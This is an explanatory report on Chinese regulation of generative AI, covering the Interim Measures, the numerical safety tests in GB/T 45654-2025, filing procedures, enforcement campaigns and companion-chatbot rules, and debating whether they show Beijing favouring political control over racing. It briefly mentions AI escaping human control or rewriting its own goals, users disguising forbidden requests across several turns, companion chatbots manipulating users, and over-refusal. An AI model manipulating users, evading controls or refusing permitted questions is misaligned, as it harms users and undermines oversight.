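# Chinese controls on generative AI content: do they show that Beijing puts political control before speed?

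## What the dispute is about

Since 15 August 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to satisfy the state about what the chatbot will say. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (the Interim Measures) govern all generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request. Before launch, companies must test their models on politically sensitive questions and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. In this report, "content controls" means all the legal and technical requirements that limit what a generative AI service may say, above all on politics.

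The United States has no federal equivalent. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary programme for government agencies to test powerful new models thirty days before release. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, writes that China has had the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations for four years, and counts more than half a dozen binding national rules. American and Chinese rules also address different risks. In The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, cites a new California law that requires companies to plan for an AI system that escapes human control or kills a large number of people. Singer says Chinese rules concentrate on information control and data protection.

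Yet China also wants to become a global leader in AI by 2030, a goal the government set in a 2017 plan. In January 2026 Xi Jinping, the country's leader, told senior officials that AI was as transformative as the steam engine or electricity, and in the same session warned that it must not "spiral out of control". Chinese companies have done far better than such heavy regulation would suggest. When the Interim Measures took effect, Sheehan writes, China's best models were far behind the American ones and the gap looked likely to widen, but it narrowed. American companies have since regained some of their advantage, helped by much more money and computing power. Sheehan does not think that regulation caused the Chinese catch-up, but the rules plainly didn't prevent it.

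Why would a government that wants to lead the world in generative AI make its own companies pass a political test before releasing their products? One intuitive answer is that it cares more about political control than about speed.

### Ranking and racing

People who cite the content controls in arguments about China and AI tend to have two questions in mind, and they often answer them together. The first is whether the rules show that the leadership puts political control above speed. The second is whether that priority would make China less likely to race, whatever the United States does.

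*The AGI Race Between the US and China Doesn't Exist*, a 2023 essay on the web forum LessWrong, argues that China is not racing the US to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across the board), partly because Beijing puts political control before speed. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, will never mention a given topic, so the essay reasons that any sufficiently powerful Chinese model will sooner or later mention the Tiananmen Square massacre. It predicts that the Party will not tolerate this, and that Chinese companies will therefore either keep their models weak or release a strong one and see the government shut it down. The essay also makes a separate argument about American export controls on chips, which does not depend on politics. It concludes that American companies should stop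 accelerating if they are doing so out of fear of a Chinese rival.

This has held up poorly as a forecast. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) places among the world's best models. The government did not shut it down, and leaders invited AI pioneers to high-level Party meetings and encouraged local governments to put AI to use faster.

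The essay's logic also has a flaw, separate from its failed forecast, that a commenter pointed out at the time. The commenter agreed that the United States would win a race in which both countries ran, but expected that if the Americans stopped, China's response would be "thanks, we'll go ahead without you". This objection doesn't dispute that Beijing ranks control above speed, because a leadership can care about control more than anything else and still continue after its rival has stopped.

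Ranking control above speed means that Chinese leaders will give up speed when the two conflict, but it doesn't determine how often they conflict. If companies can meet the content rules easily, leaders who put control first will seldom have to give up any speed. Leaders might even come to see American superiority in AI as a threat to their hold on power, and putting control first would then give them a reason to hurry. Conversely, a government that valued speed above everything might still not race, because it lacked chips or because copying the leader was cheaper.

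The words "whatever the United States does" also require that China's pace not depend much on American conduct, and there are reasons to think it might. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual deal. If that is right, what China does depends partly on the terms on offer, and nobody could infer it from a domestic regulation about chatbots.

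Some writers draw a more modest conclusion from the same evidence, which is about as much as the rules can support without further argument. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, an article in the AI newsletter Obsolete, cites China's regulation and official statements against American hawks who assert that China is racing. It also concedes that world leaders have an incentive to exaggerate their goodwill and that the significance of the rules is not entirely clear.

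### Why the answer matters

American politicians usually cite competition with China as the reason not to slow AI development. Trump called off the signing of a stricter version of the June order, with ninety days of testing, hours before the ceremony. He told reporters, "We're leading China," and said the order might get in the way of that lead.

The argument sharpened in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading American AI company, called for AI developers to improve their models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes three steps: outside evaluators would work inside the companies, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on standards and limits, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". Three days after the essay appeared, Mike Johnson, the Speaker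 of the House of Representatives, said that there could be no moratorium without losing the edge to China. Qi (2026) relays the remark from Reuters in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published in the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. Some supporters of a slowdown share this worry. Anthropic has itself argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

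If China would hold back on its own because its leaders won't let AI develop faster than they can control it, then fear of China racing ahead is a weak reason for the United States to hurry. If China wouldn't hold back, American restraint alone may fail to slow the race and might only change who leads it.

Parrack (2026) takes a position between those two in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, treating China as a serious rival but concluding that the United States has room to slow down. Parrack puts the American lead in research at only a few months, but the lead in computing power at about nine to one, and says that research speed increasingly depends on computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the computing advantage at ten to one and estimates that this amounts to a lead of one to two years. Both estimates could be far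 off, but they show that even if China would race, whether America must hurry also depends on the size of its lead.

The Chinese reaction so far has been cold. Amodei's essay also asked Washington not to sell advanced chips to China, and China's commerce ministry called it further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "Development is paramount". He did allow for restrictions on systems that could rewrite their own goals (Kanchwala, 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*). But Gao is an adviser and was answering American executives, so his remarks may not show how Chinese leaders would treat a serious offer from the American government.

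### Racing, fast following and the frontier

The frontier is the level of the most capable AI models at a given time. Racing means speeding up frontier development to reach a capability before a rival, to the detriment of other aims. Fast following means staying close behind the leader by adopting what has been shown to work, without trying to arrive first.

China's response to ChatGPT illustrates the difference between fast following and racing. The American company OpenAI set a new standard for chatbots when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Companies all over China then set about building something similar, and by March 2023 the search company Baidu had an invitation-only chatbot called Ernie Bot. This was fast following, because OpenAI had already taken the risk of finding out whether such a chatbot would work, and Baidu could build on the result. If China had been racing, the government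 might, for instance, have pooled the country's best chips in a single project to build something that OpenAI had not yet built, and waived the political tests to save a few months.

Racing for the lead and fast following differ in their aim and in what a country sacrifices for it, and a country's distance from the leader is a poor guide to either. DeepSeek-R1 brought a Chinese company to the frontier, or very near it, but a fast follower can also get that far. *Gwern on creating your own AI race*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers the idea that fast following is China's actual strategy. One participant quotes the physicist Steve Hsu, who returned from Beijing reporting "quiet confidence" that China would stay abreast of AI even if it "may not fully catch up". This is a visitor's impression from conversations with people Hsu does not name, so it is little more than suggestive.

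It also matters whether the state or its companies are supposed to be racing. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in a widely read blog post of having "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). Liu describes pressure from other companies, whose models would end Liu's career just the same if Liu slacked off. Companies can race in this way while their government is content to follow. An article in The Wire China similarly argues that the race to AGI is between American companies, with the spectre of a Chinese AGI as the justification. The dispute about content controls is mostly about what the Chinese state would do, so the behaviour of Chinese companies bears on it only indirectly.

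### Who makes the rules

"Beijing" is shorthand for several bodies that do not always want the same thing. The Party leadership, meaning Xi and a small circle of senior officials, is at the top. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, found that Xi sets the direction of AI policy and has the final say, but saw no sign that he had personally dictated the early AI regulations. Those regulations lacked the uncompromising quality of policies that Xi takes over, and Sheehan could trace many of their provisions to Chinese academics and think tanks.

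The CAC, which regulates online content, wrote the drafts, so the rules' focus on content may partly reflect the agency's job rather than the leadership's priorities. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, signed the Interim Measures second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. Signature order is a rough measure of influence in the Chinese system, and the Carnegie Endowment paper treats the NDRC's position as a sign that economic concerns had gained influence.

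The dispute also involves the companies that have to comply, among them Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu. Some have tried to influence the rules. Baidu quietly lobbied for changes to the draft of the Interim Measures, and a Hong Kong lawyer who has represented Alibaba told reporters for an article in The Star that influential technology companies have won changes to other drafts. Compliance is still a burden. Before its stock-market listing in January 2026, Zhipu warned investors that it could not be sure regulators would always find it in compliance.

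The CAC had already written rules for related technologies when chatbots arrived. In 2017 the Party turned against ByteDance's news apps, whose algorithms chose what people read, and the dispute eventually led to a regulation on recommendation algorithms, in force from March 2022. It created algorithm filing, often translated as "algorithm registration", which requires services that can shape public opinion to submit details of their algorithms to the CAC. A second regulation, in force from January 2023, covered synthetic media such as deepfakes and required labels on them. The CAC and its co-signatories had issued it on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out. Officials quickly decided that it did not suit chatbots. The CAC published a draft regulation on generative AI in April 2023 and the final Interim Measures, which were considerably less strict, in July.

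Analysts have drawn three conclusions from this record. Some hold that the leadership puts political control first and will accept slower progress in AI to maintain that control. Others think Beijing adjusts control to keep pace, loosening the rules when China seems to be falling behind and tightening them when its position seems strong. A third group argues that control and technical ambition support each other, because the Party will push hardest on a technology it trusts itself to govern.

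## How a chatbot is approved for the Chinese public

How much the content controls slow a company down depends on what they require and at what stage. Songhe, an imaginary company, wants to train its own language model and offer it to the Chinese public as a general chatbot. Two texts govern most of the work. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) set out the legal duties in twenty-four short articles. The safety standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, turns some of those duties into numerical tests. It took effect on 1 November 2025.

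### Which services the rules cover

Article 2 applies the Interim Measures to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. The Interim Measures therefore don't apply to Songhe while it trains its model and tests it on its own staff. They still wouldn't apply if its engineers used the model to write code for years, or if Songhe served only customers abroad.

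Once a chatbot is open to the public, some of its provider's duties also cover how the model was trained. Article 7 requires a provider to train on lawfully obtained data, respect intellectual property and have consent for personal information. A company that plans a public launch therefore has a reason to follow the rules from the first day of data collection, before they legally apply to it. Songhe would still be covered if it left the chatbot to others, because Article 22 counts a company as a provider if it offers its model through an interface that other software can call. The rules also cover foreign services. If one of them breaks the rules, Article 20 directs the CAC to ask other agencies to take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it.

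Article 3 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023) commits the state to equal emphasis on development and security, and to "tolerant and cautious" supervision that varies with the type of service. The official Chinese text lists development first. Both sides of the dispute can quote this article, but it helps neither much, because it doesn't settle whether an official should choose a faster launch or a safer one.

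### What a chatbot may not say

The political rule is in Article 4, which requires providers to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", twelve values promoted by the Party that include patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The article bans content that incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, encourages separatism, or undermines unity and social stability. The same sentence bans terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". Four further items, which have little to do with politics, cover discrimination, intellectual property and unfair competition, the rights of individuals, and the accuracy and transparency of the service.

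Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content. If a user coaxes Songhe's chatbot into insulting a national leader, Songhe is responsible for the insult, whether or not the user is punished.

The safety standard lists 31 types of risk. Eight violate the Core Socialist Values, nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, apply to services in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance.

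The eight risks in the first group repeat the wording of Article 4 almost exactly, and the standard doesn't define what harms the national image. Songhe has to write its own test questions and criteria for judging the answers. The standard sets an exact limit on failures but defines them vaguely, so a truthful answer about a famine might pass at one company and fail at another.

### Checking the training data

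Songhe first checks its data sources, which may be websites, commercial suppliers or open-source datasets. It takes a random sample from each source and counts the items with "illegal and unhealthy" content, which covers every risk type except the two for sensitive fields. If more than 5 percent of the sampled items contain such content, Songhe may not collect from that source. After collection, it checks the data again with the same limit.

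Suppose Songhe samples 1,000 pages from each of two websites. On a discussion forum, 62 pages fail, or 6.2 percent, so Songhe must give up the whole forum, even though the great majority of its pages are harmless. On a news site, 30 pages fail, or 3 percent. Songhe may use that site but must still remove the bad pages, because the standard requires companies to filter all training data before use. They can filter it with keyword lists, with classification models (programs that sort content into categories) or by hand.

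Appendix B of the standard describes how to check whether the filtering worked. People read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96 percent must pass. Software then checks at least a tenth of all the data, of which at least 98 percent must pass. The keyword list needs at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each of the eight risks under the Core Socialist Values and 100 for each form of discrimination. Songhe must update the list at least once a week, so it can presumably cover new political sensitivities, such as a scandal involving an official, within days.

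The 2025 standard took these numbers from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), a 2024 technical document from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Companies such as Alibaba and Baidu helped to draft both texts. The 2024 document also barred companies from training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws, but the data-source rules in the 2025 standard contain no such ban. That may matter less than it seems, since the 5 percent limit and the filtering still apply to anything that Songhe brings in from the foreign internet.

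### Testing the answers

The main test of a finished model applies to the model's own output, before other software alters it. As the standard is written, Songhe therefore can't pass by training an unrestricted model and putting a keyword filter in front of it. It has to change how the model behaves, for example by training it further on answers that people have labelled for safety. At least one reviewer must approve each label.

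Songhe also has to prepare three banks of questions and update them at least monthly. One tests whether answers contain any of the 31 risks, another holds questions the chatbot should refuse, and the third holds questions it should not refuse. The last column below is calculated from the smallest permitted sample.

| What the test measures | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Threshold | Failures allowed |
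|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | at least 90% pass | 100 |
| Refusal of questions it should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | at least 95% refused | 15 |
| Refusal of questions it should answer | 500 questions | 300 | at most 5% refused | 15 |

If Songhe draws 1,000 questions from the first bank and finds a risk in 93 of the answers, the pass rate is 90.7 percent and the model passes. With 101 bad answers, the rate would be 89.9 percent and Songhe would have to go back to training. The model has to reach 90 percent on two samples, one judged by people and the other by software.

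Every failing answer counts the same, whatever the type of risk. Three of the 31 types are political in the narrow sense: subversion, harm to national security or image, and separatism. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each, or 150 out of 2,000. If Songhe included only that minimum, a sample of 1,000 would hold about 75 of them. The chatbot could give a forbidden answer to every one and still pass, as long as it failed no more than about 25 of the other questions.

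The refusal test closes this gap. Its bank of 500 questions must include at least 20 on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, so at least 60 cover the three political risks. A sample of 300 would include about 36 of these, and a chatbot that answered all of them would far exceed its allowance of 15. The political pressure in the testing therefore comes mainly from the refusal test, because the well-known 90 percent figure is a broad measure in which politics is guaranteed only a small share.

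The third test, by contrast, penalizes a chatbot for refusing too much. Under the safety standard, a chatbot must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to draw out illegal content, and must answer all others. The question bank for this test has to cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups, beliefs and "heroic martyrs", along with subjects such as gender and health. A question about how the National People's Congress works belongs there. Songhe's chatbot will fail if it changes the subject whenever Chinese politics comes up. Its answers must also avoid the 31 risks, so Songhe's safest course is to train the model to give the official account.

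Penalizing a chatbot for refusing too much makes the test harder in one way, because it is easier to train a model to refuse than to give a fluent and acceptable answer. But the penalty also keeps the product useful. A regulator who cared only about blocking forbidden words would have no reason to impose it.

It is less certain how strictly companies must meet these numbers. GB/T marks a national standard as recommended, not mandatory, and the 2025 text labels Appendix B "for reference", although the main text also lists the 90 percent pass rate as a requirement. TC260-003 recommended sizes for the question banks but required the sample sizes and thresholds. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which translated both texts, writes in its introduction to the safety standard that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the "cutthroat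 competition" in the industry. Still, one stated purpose of the standard is to support the filing procedure, and a company that needs a filing has little to gain from ignoring the test that goes with it.

### Why the published numbers differ

Some press reports give much larger numbers for these tests. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* cites a 2024 Wall Street Journal report that companies had to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether a model gave safe answers. They also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party. The Journal attributed the figures to unnamed people familiar with the matter. Press reports in 2025 described a far smaller test of 2,000 questions, with a refusal rate of 95 percent.

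The 2025 figures match the safety standard, but they belong to different tests. The bank for the general output test must hold at least 2,000 questions, and the 95 percent refusal requirement applies only to questions from a separate refusal bank.

No published document contains the 2024 figures, but they don't contradict the documents, which set minimums. Officials may have asked for more than the text required. Companies may also have chosen to prepare more, since they had to refresh the banks every month and an unexpected failure would have delayed them. The people who spoke to the Journal could also have been describing the demands on a few large firms.

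TC260 set the minimum at 2,000 questions in February 2024, months before the figure of 70,000 appeared in the press, and the written requirement stayed the same. The difference between the figures is therefore not evidence that Beijing cut the test. Any reduction would have been in unpublished practice, and it can't be confirmed from the press figures alone.

The 2024 report is more useful on how much of the refusal bank was political. The standard's minimums would allow questions on the three narrowly political risks to make up as little as 12 percent of the bank. If companies really filled half of theirs with political questions, either officials or the companies themselves, out of caution, gave politics much more weight than the published standard does.

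### Filing and registration

Now that Songhe has a model that passes, it must complete two procedures with confusingly similar names before it can launch the chatbot. A third procedure is for companies that build on someone else's model.

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a safety assessment and an algorithm filing from any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". A general chatbot that discusses the news with the public easily fits that description. Algorithm filing covers far more than chatbots. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm's overview of Chinese AI regulation (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), explains that the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms cover systems that generate content, personalise feeds, rank items, filter search results or make scheduling decisions. The 2023 rules on synthetic media extended the duty to companies that supply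 the underlying technology. So an algorithm filing by itself doesn't show that a company has passed the tests for chatbots, because the company might have made it for a video app's feed.

Generative AI filing is the fuller review, and companies submit their test results as part of it. Article 17 does not mention it separately, but the CAC runs it as a distinct procedure under the Interim Measures. Under TC260-003, the company assessed itself clause by clause or hired an outside assessor, and submitted the report with its filing. A self-assessment had to be signed by at least three people: the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of its legality. A company could report that it met the requirements only in part if it explained why, and the regulator had to decide whether that was good enough.

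The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) describes the current procedure in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), its notice of newly filed services for September and October 2026. Songhe applies through its local CAC office, and the filing is complete once the national CAC has accepted it.

App registration is lighter than filing. If a second company added a chat function to its cooking app by calling Songhe's model, it would have no model of its own to test, so it would register with the local office and rely on Songhe's filing. TC260-003 required a company that built a service on another firm's foundation model to choose one already on file with the authorities. By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the generative AI filing and 955 apps or functions the registration.

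In practice, a "filing" works more like a licence than a notification. The CAC's notice requires every launched app to display the name of the model it uses and its filing or launch number, either prominently or on the product page. App stores help enforce this. Huawei's store checks for the filing, and in November 2026 Apple gave developers a page for submitting compliance declarations for generative AI apps in mainland China, as TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026) reports. A company that skipped the procedure would struggle to reach users even if no official noticed.

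### After the launch

Songhe's chatbot is now public and will eventually write something forbidden. When it does, Article 14 requires Songhe to stop and remove the output, correct the fault (for example, by training the model further), and report the matter to the authorities. If a user uses the chatbot to break the law, Songhe must warn the user or limit or suspend their service, keep the records, and report the violation.

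TC260-003 required companies to take measures, such as suspending service, after a user entered three illegal or unhealthy inputs in a row or five in a day. The 2025 safety standard keeps the principle but lets each company choose and announce its own limit. Songhe has to reassess the model's safety after an important update.

Article 21 mostly leaves penalties to other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data. Where those laws are silent, officials can warn the company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the fault by a deadline. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the circumstances are serious. Criminal law applies in the most serious cases.

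The rules allow a chatbot 100 bad answers in a test of 1,000, and they treat a bad answer after launch as a fault to repair and report. The 2023 LessWrong essay on the missing AGI race had assumed that the Party could not live with a chatbot that might one day mention Tiananmen. A slip that embarrassed the leadership could still end a service, however, because the Interim Measures don't define "serious". The chance of that is hard to estimate from the text, but a company may worry about it more than about any of the percentages.

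### Labelling rules and clean-up campaigns

In 2025 and 2026 the CAC added new duties and looked for companies and users who ignored existing ones. By the CAC's own account, most of this activity concerned fraud, labelling and minors.

The labelling rules took effect in September 2025. They require AI-generated text, images, audio and video to carry visible or embedded marks, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The rules are mainly meant to prevent deception. A label doesn't stop a chatbot from criticising the Party, although it may help officials trace a fake that embarrasses them.

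The CAC also runs campaigns of intensive enforcement, including a three-month one launched in April 2025. China IP Law Update's *China Launches Special Campaign* (2025) quotes the plan, which started with illegal AI applications and missing labels, then moved to people who used AI to spread rumours, false information and pornography. CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) reports that by June the authorities had acted against more than 3,500 AI products and removed over 960,000 items. It gives face-swapping and voice-cloning as typical targets.

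A larger campaign began in April 2026. The CAC's account of the first phase, in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), lists four problems: models without the required filing or registration, weak safety review, poisoned training data and missing labels. The authorities acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products and took down nine open-source datasets. This phase is the most closely tied to political control, because it punished companies for avoiding the procedure that includes the political tests. Even so, the examples are mixed. The CAC praised Zhipu for a system that catches users who disguise their intentions over several turns of conversation, and the AI company MiniMax for blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software.

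The second phase dealt with content. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) reports that the authorities removed 5.61 million items and took action against 49,000 accounts by early September. It describes seven kinds of case:

- vulgar AI remakes of classic novels such as *Journey to the West*
- false information, including invented disasters and rescues
- impersonation of public figures
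- violent and vulgar images
- content that harms minors
- automated accounts that post and comment in bulk
- AI characters with sexual profiles or dialogue

None of these is openly political. The invented disasters come closest, because a rumour about a flood can turn into a complaint about the government's response, and Article 4 lists "fake and harmful information" in the same sentence as subversion.

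The list is weak evidence that the CAC has lost interest in politics. The agency chose which cases to publish, did not break down the 5.61 million items by subject, and was unlikely to publicise the political material it found. The tests before launch also remove much of the political content that a campaign would otherwise have to look for. The campaigns do show that the CAC spends a good deal of its effort on problems any regulator might recognise, so the volume of Chinese AI enforcement is a poor measure of political censorship.

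### Companions and agents

If Songhe's chatbot starts to act as a friend or lover, it also falls under the interim rules on human-like AI companions that five agencies led by the CAC issued in April 2026. The rules took effect on 15 July and cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering and work assistants that involve no such interaction, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026).

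Guo (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, lists the prohibitions. The first repeats the Interim Measures' ban on subversion and separatism. The ones after it cover harms that have little to do with the state: encouraging suicide, extracting secrets or personal information, giving children unsafe ideas, making users emotionally dependent, and manipulating them into bad decisions.

Companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative (Zhang and Cai, 2026, *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规*). A companion service that reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users must send a safety assessment to the provincial CAC office. If a user seems to be growing dependent, the service must remind them, for example with a pop-up, that they are talking to a machine.

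Regulators have addressed agents less specifically. The word usually means software that carries out tasks for a user, but the agents in the campaign's seventh group of cases were AI characters on chat platforms, with cover pictures and profiles. The CAC punished their operators under rules on obscenity and the protection of minors. Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that the regulator published an "AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0" in September 2026 that extends oversight to agents and open-source models. Mills also reports that Jianying, a video editor, and Jimeng AI, an image generator, were penalised for labelling violations. Mills writes for a small news site, so both reports need confirmation from the CAC's own documents.

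In Legal Daily's *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* (2026), the scholar Chen Zihan argues that Chinese regulation began with data and networks, moved on to content and has now reached the relationship between people and machines. A companion chatbot can manipulate someone through a long series of messages that are each legal, and a test that marks answers one at a time will miss it. Chen's account fits the companion rules well, but the older concern with content remains, and even a companion that never harms its user is forbidden to question the socialist system.

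## The case that political control comes first

A ban on subversion that covers even companion chatbots makes sense if China's leaders see language models as a possible danger to their own position. Analysts who think that political control comes first believe the leaders do see them that way, and their argument runs as follows:

1. The Communist Party's first aim is to stay in power.
2. Nobody can make a language model fully predictable.
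3. A model that may say forbidden things threatens the Party's hold on power.
4. The Party will therefore accept weaker models, or later ones, to avoid that threat.

### From staying in power to weaker models

The Party states openly in its documents that it aims to stay in power. In April 2022 the office of the Central National Security Commission and the Party's propaganda department published a textbook on national security for officials at every level. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Uphold the Predominant Position of Political Security*, an English version of one chapter, gives the official definition of political security, which is protecting the Party's ruling position and China's socialist system. The textbook gives a full chapter to political security but to no other kind, including military security.

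Most governments want to stay in power, so this alone would prove little. But the textbook also offers a theory of how the Party could lose power. It says that the collapse of a state often begins "in the realm of thought", and it tells officials to guard against this on the internet, in schools, and among religious and ethnic minorities. Chatbots that answer political questions for millions of people belong on that list.

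The internet regulator's own theorists had gone further in September 2017, when they wrote in Qiushi, the Party's leading theoretical journal, that the Party could not stay in power for long if it could not get past the "hurdle" of the internet. The Diplomat (2017) quotes the line as a sign that the Party saw control of cyberspace as a matter of survival. Triolo and Webster (2017), in *China's Strategic Thinking on Building Power in Cyberspace*, describe the article's author as a previously unknown body under the CAC. Because the CAC polices the internet, it has an interest in presenting the internet as a threat to the Party's survival, so the line is better evidence of the CAC's outlook than of Xi's.

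The claim about predictability rests on how language models work. A model builds its answer one word or part of a word at a time, usually picking each from a range of likely continuations. Developers can train it to make some answers very unlikely, but they have no list of everything it could say, and users find ways to disguise forbidden questions. A chatbot that wrote ten million replies a day and gave a forbidden answer only once in every million would still break the rules about ten times a day. China's safety standard evidently allows for such failures, since a model can pass its main test while failing up to a tenth of the questions.

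Still, weak models are unpredictable too. Unpredictability would limit China's progress only if more capable models were harder to control. They might be easier to control, because they may also be better at following their developers' instructions.

Those who think Beijing puts political control first can point to a difference between chatbots and social media to explain why a few bad answers might threaten a party with about a hundred million members. When someone posts a forbidden opinion, censors can delete the post and punish the person who wrote it. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user in a private conversation, and the user knows the state has approved the product. Woo (2025), in *China is worried AI threatens party rule*, reported for The Wall Street Journal that Beijing fears AI could destabilise society. A passage quoted in Political Wire's *China Is Worried AI Threatens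 Party Rule* (2025) singles out chatbots because their answers might lead people to question the Party.

The evidence for this fear is weaker than it looks. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that the authorities removed nearly a million AI-generated items in three months. But those removals probably came from the CAC's spring 2025 campaign, which typically targeted face-swapping and voice-cloning. Xi may also be less worried than his regulators. In November 2025 he led a session of the Politburo, the Party's top policy-making body, on governing the internet. In their introduction to CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), a translation of the official summary, the translators write that he appears to see AI more as a help in controlling the internet than as a threat to that control. He could hold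 that view and still be wary of an untested chatbot, but it doesn't suggest that he would rather go without the technology.

Leaders who fear chatbots may also fear falling behind. Semafor, citing the Journal, reports that some officials hesitate to regulate too much in case China ends up with "second-tier status" behind the United States. Whether the Party would accept weaker or delayed models depends on which fear is greater, and general statements about political security don't show which is.

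### Two versions from 2023

The LessWrong essay on the missing AGI race, by a user called Eva_B, takes the argument furthest. Eva_B wrote that the Party has no interest in reaching AGI by building ever larger language models, because it cannot control them reliably, and that it wants narrow, dependable AI for censoring the internet and watching citizens. As evidence, Eva_B noted that Chinese researchers wrote a disproportionate share of the highly cited papers on surveillance and computer vision, while Americans led in deep learning, the broader method behind language models.

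Chinese chatbots seemed to support this view. Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March 2023 with pre-recorded clips instead of a live demonstration. Early users found it slightly worse than GPT-3, an OpenAI model then almost three years old, and it avoided political questions. When the CAC published its draft rules in April, they banned content that subverts state power. Eva_B interpreted this as meaning that China would prohibit powerful language models altogether, since any of them might one day produce such content.

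This was an understandable misreading at the time. A government can ban certain content without banning every system that could produce it, and the final Interim Measures treat a forbidden answer as a fault to correct and report.

Eva_B also argued that China's ageing population, rising labour costs and problems with food security and public health endanger the Party more than second place in AGI would, and expected the Party to spend less on domestic chips as a result. This argument is stronger than the one about Tiananmen because it doesn't require the leadership to panic over a chatbot's answers, though it still assumes the leadership will go on believing that second place in AI is safe.

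Eva_B predicted from this that Chinese models would either stay weak or be shut down after a scandal. The prediction of weakness is hard to use as a test of the Party's priorities, because Eva_B allowed that companies might either weaken their models to comply or lack computing power. If Chinese models had stayed weak, American chip controls could have explained it just as well as censorship.

A later forum post, *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, includes the essay in a list of failed predictions. One reply defended the reasoning, arguing that China still lacks computing power, the Party still values stability, and China is following fast behind the Americans rather than racing them. This is a fair defence of the premises but not of the forecast, which did not allow for a fast follower with strong models.

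Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding made a more careful case the same year in "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess", published in Foreign Affairs. They were answering Americans who cited competition with China as a reason not to regulate AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that regulation might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else" would make faster progress. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had claimed in 2021 that China was not busy stopping things because of regulation.

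Toner, Xiao and Ding replied that Chinese developers already worked in a far more restrictive setting than American ones. A rule in force since January 2023 required companies to "dispel rumors" spread with their products, and in practice a rumor could be any claim that departed from the Party line. The April draft would have made them verify the truth of their training data, which is daunting for anyone who trains on large parts of the web. They added that existing methods for limiting a model's output worked "more like sledgehammers than scalpels", so a company that wanted to keep its chatbot off forbidden topics had to make it less useful on permitted ones. The head of one Chinese company joked to Xiao that Chinese models weren't even allowed to count to ten, because they would have to say eight and nine, and 89 recalls the Tiananmen protests of 1989.

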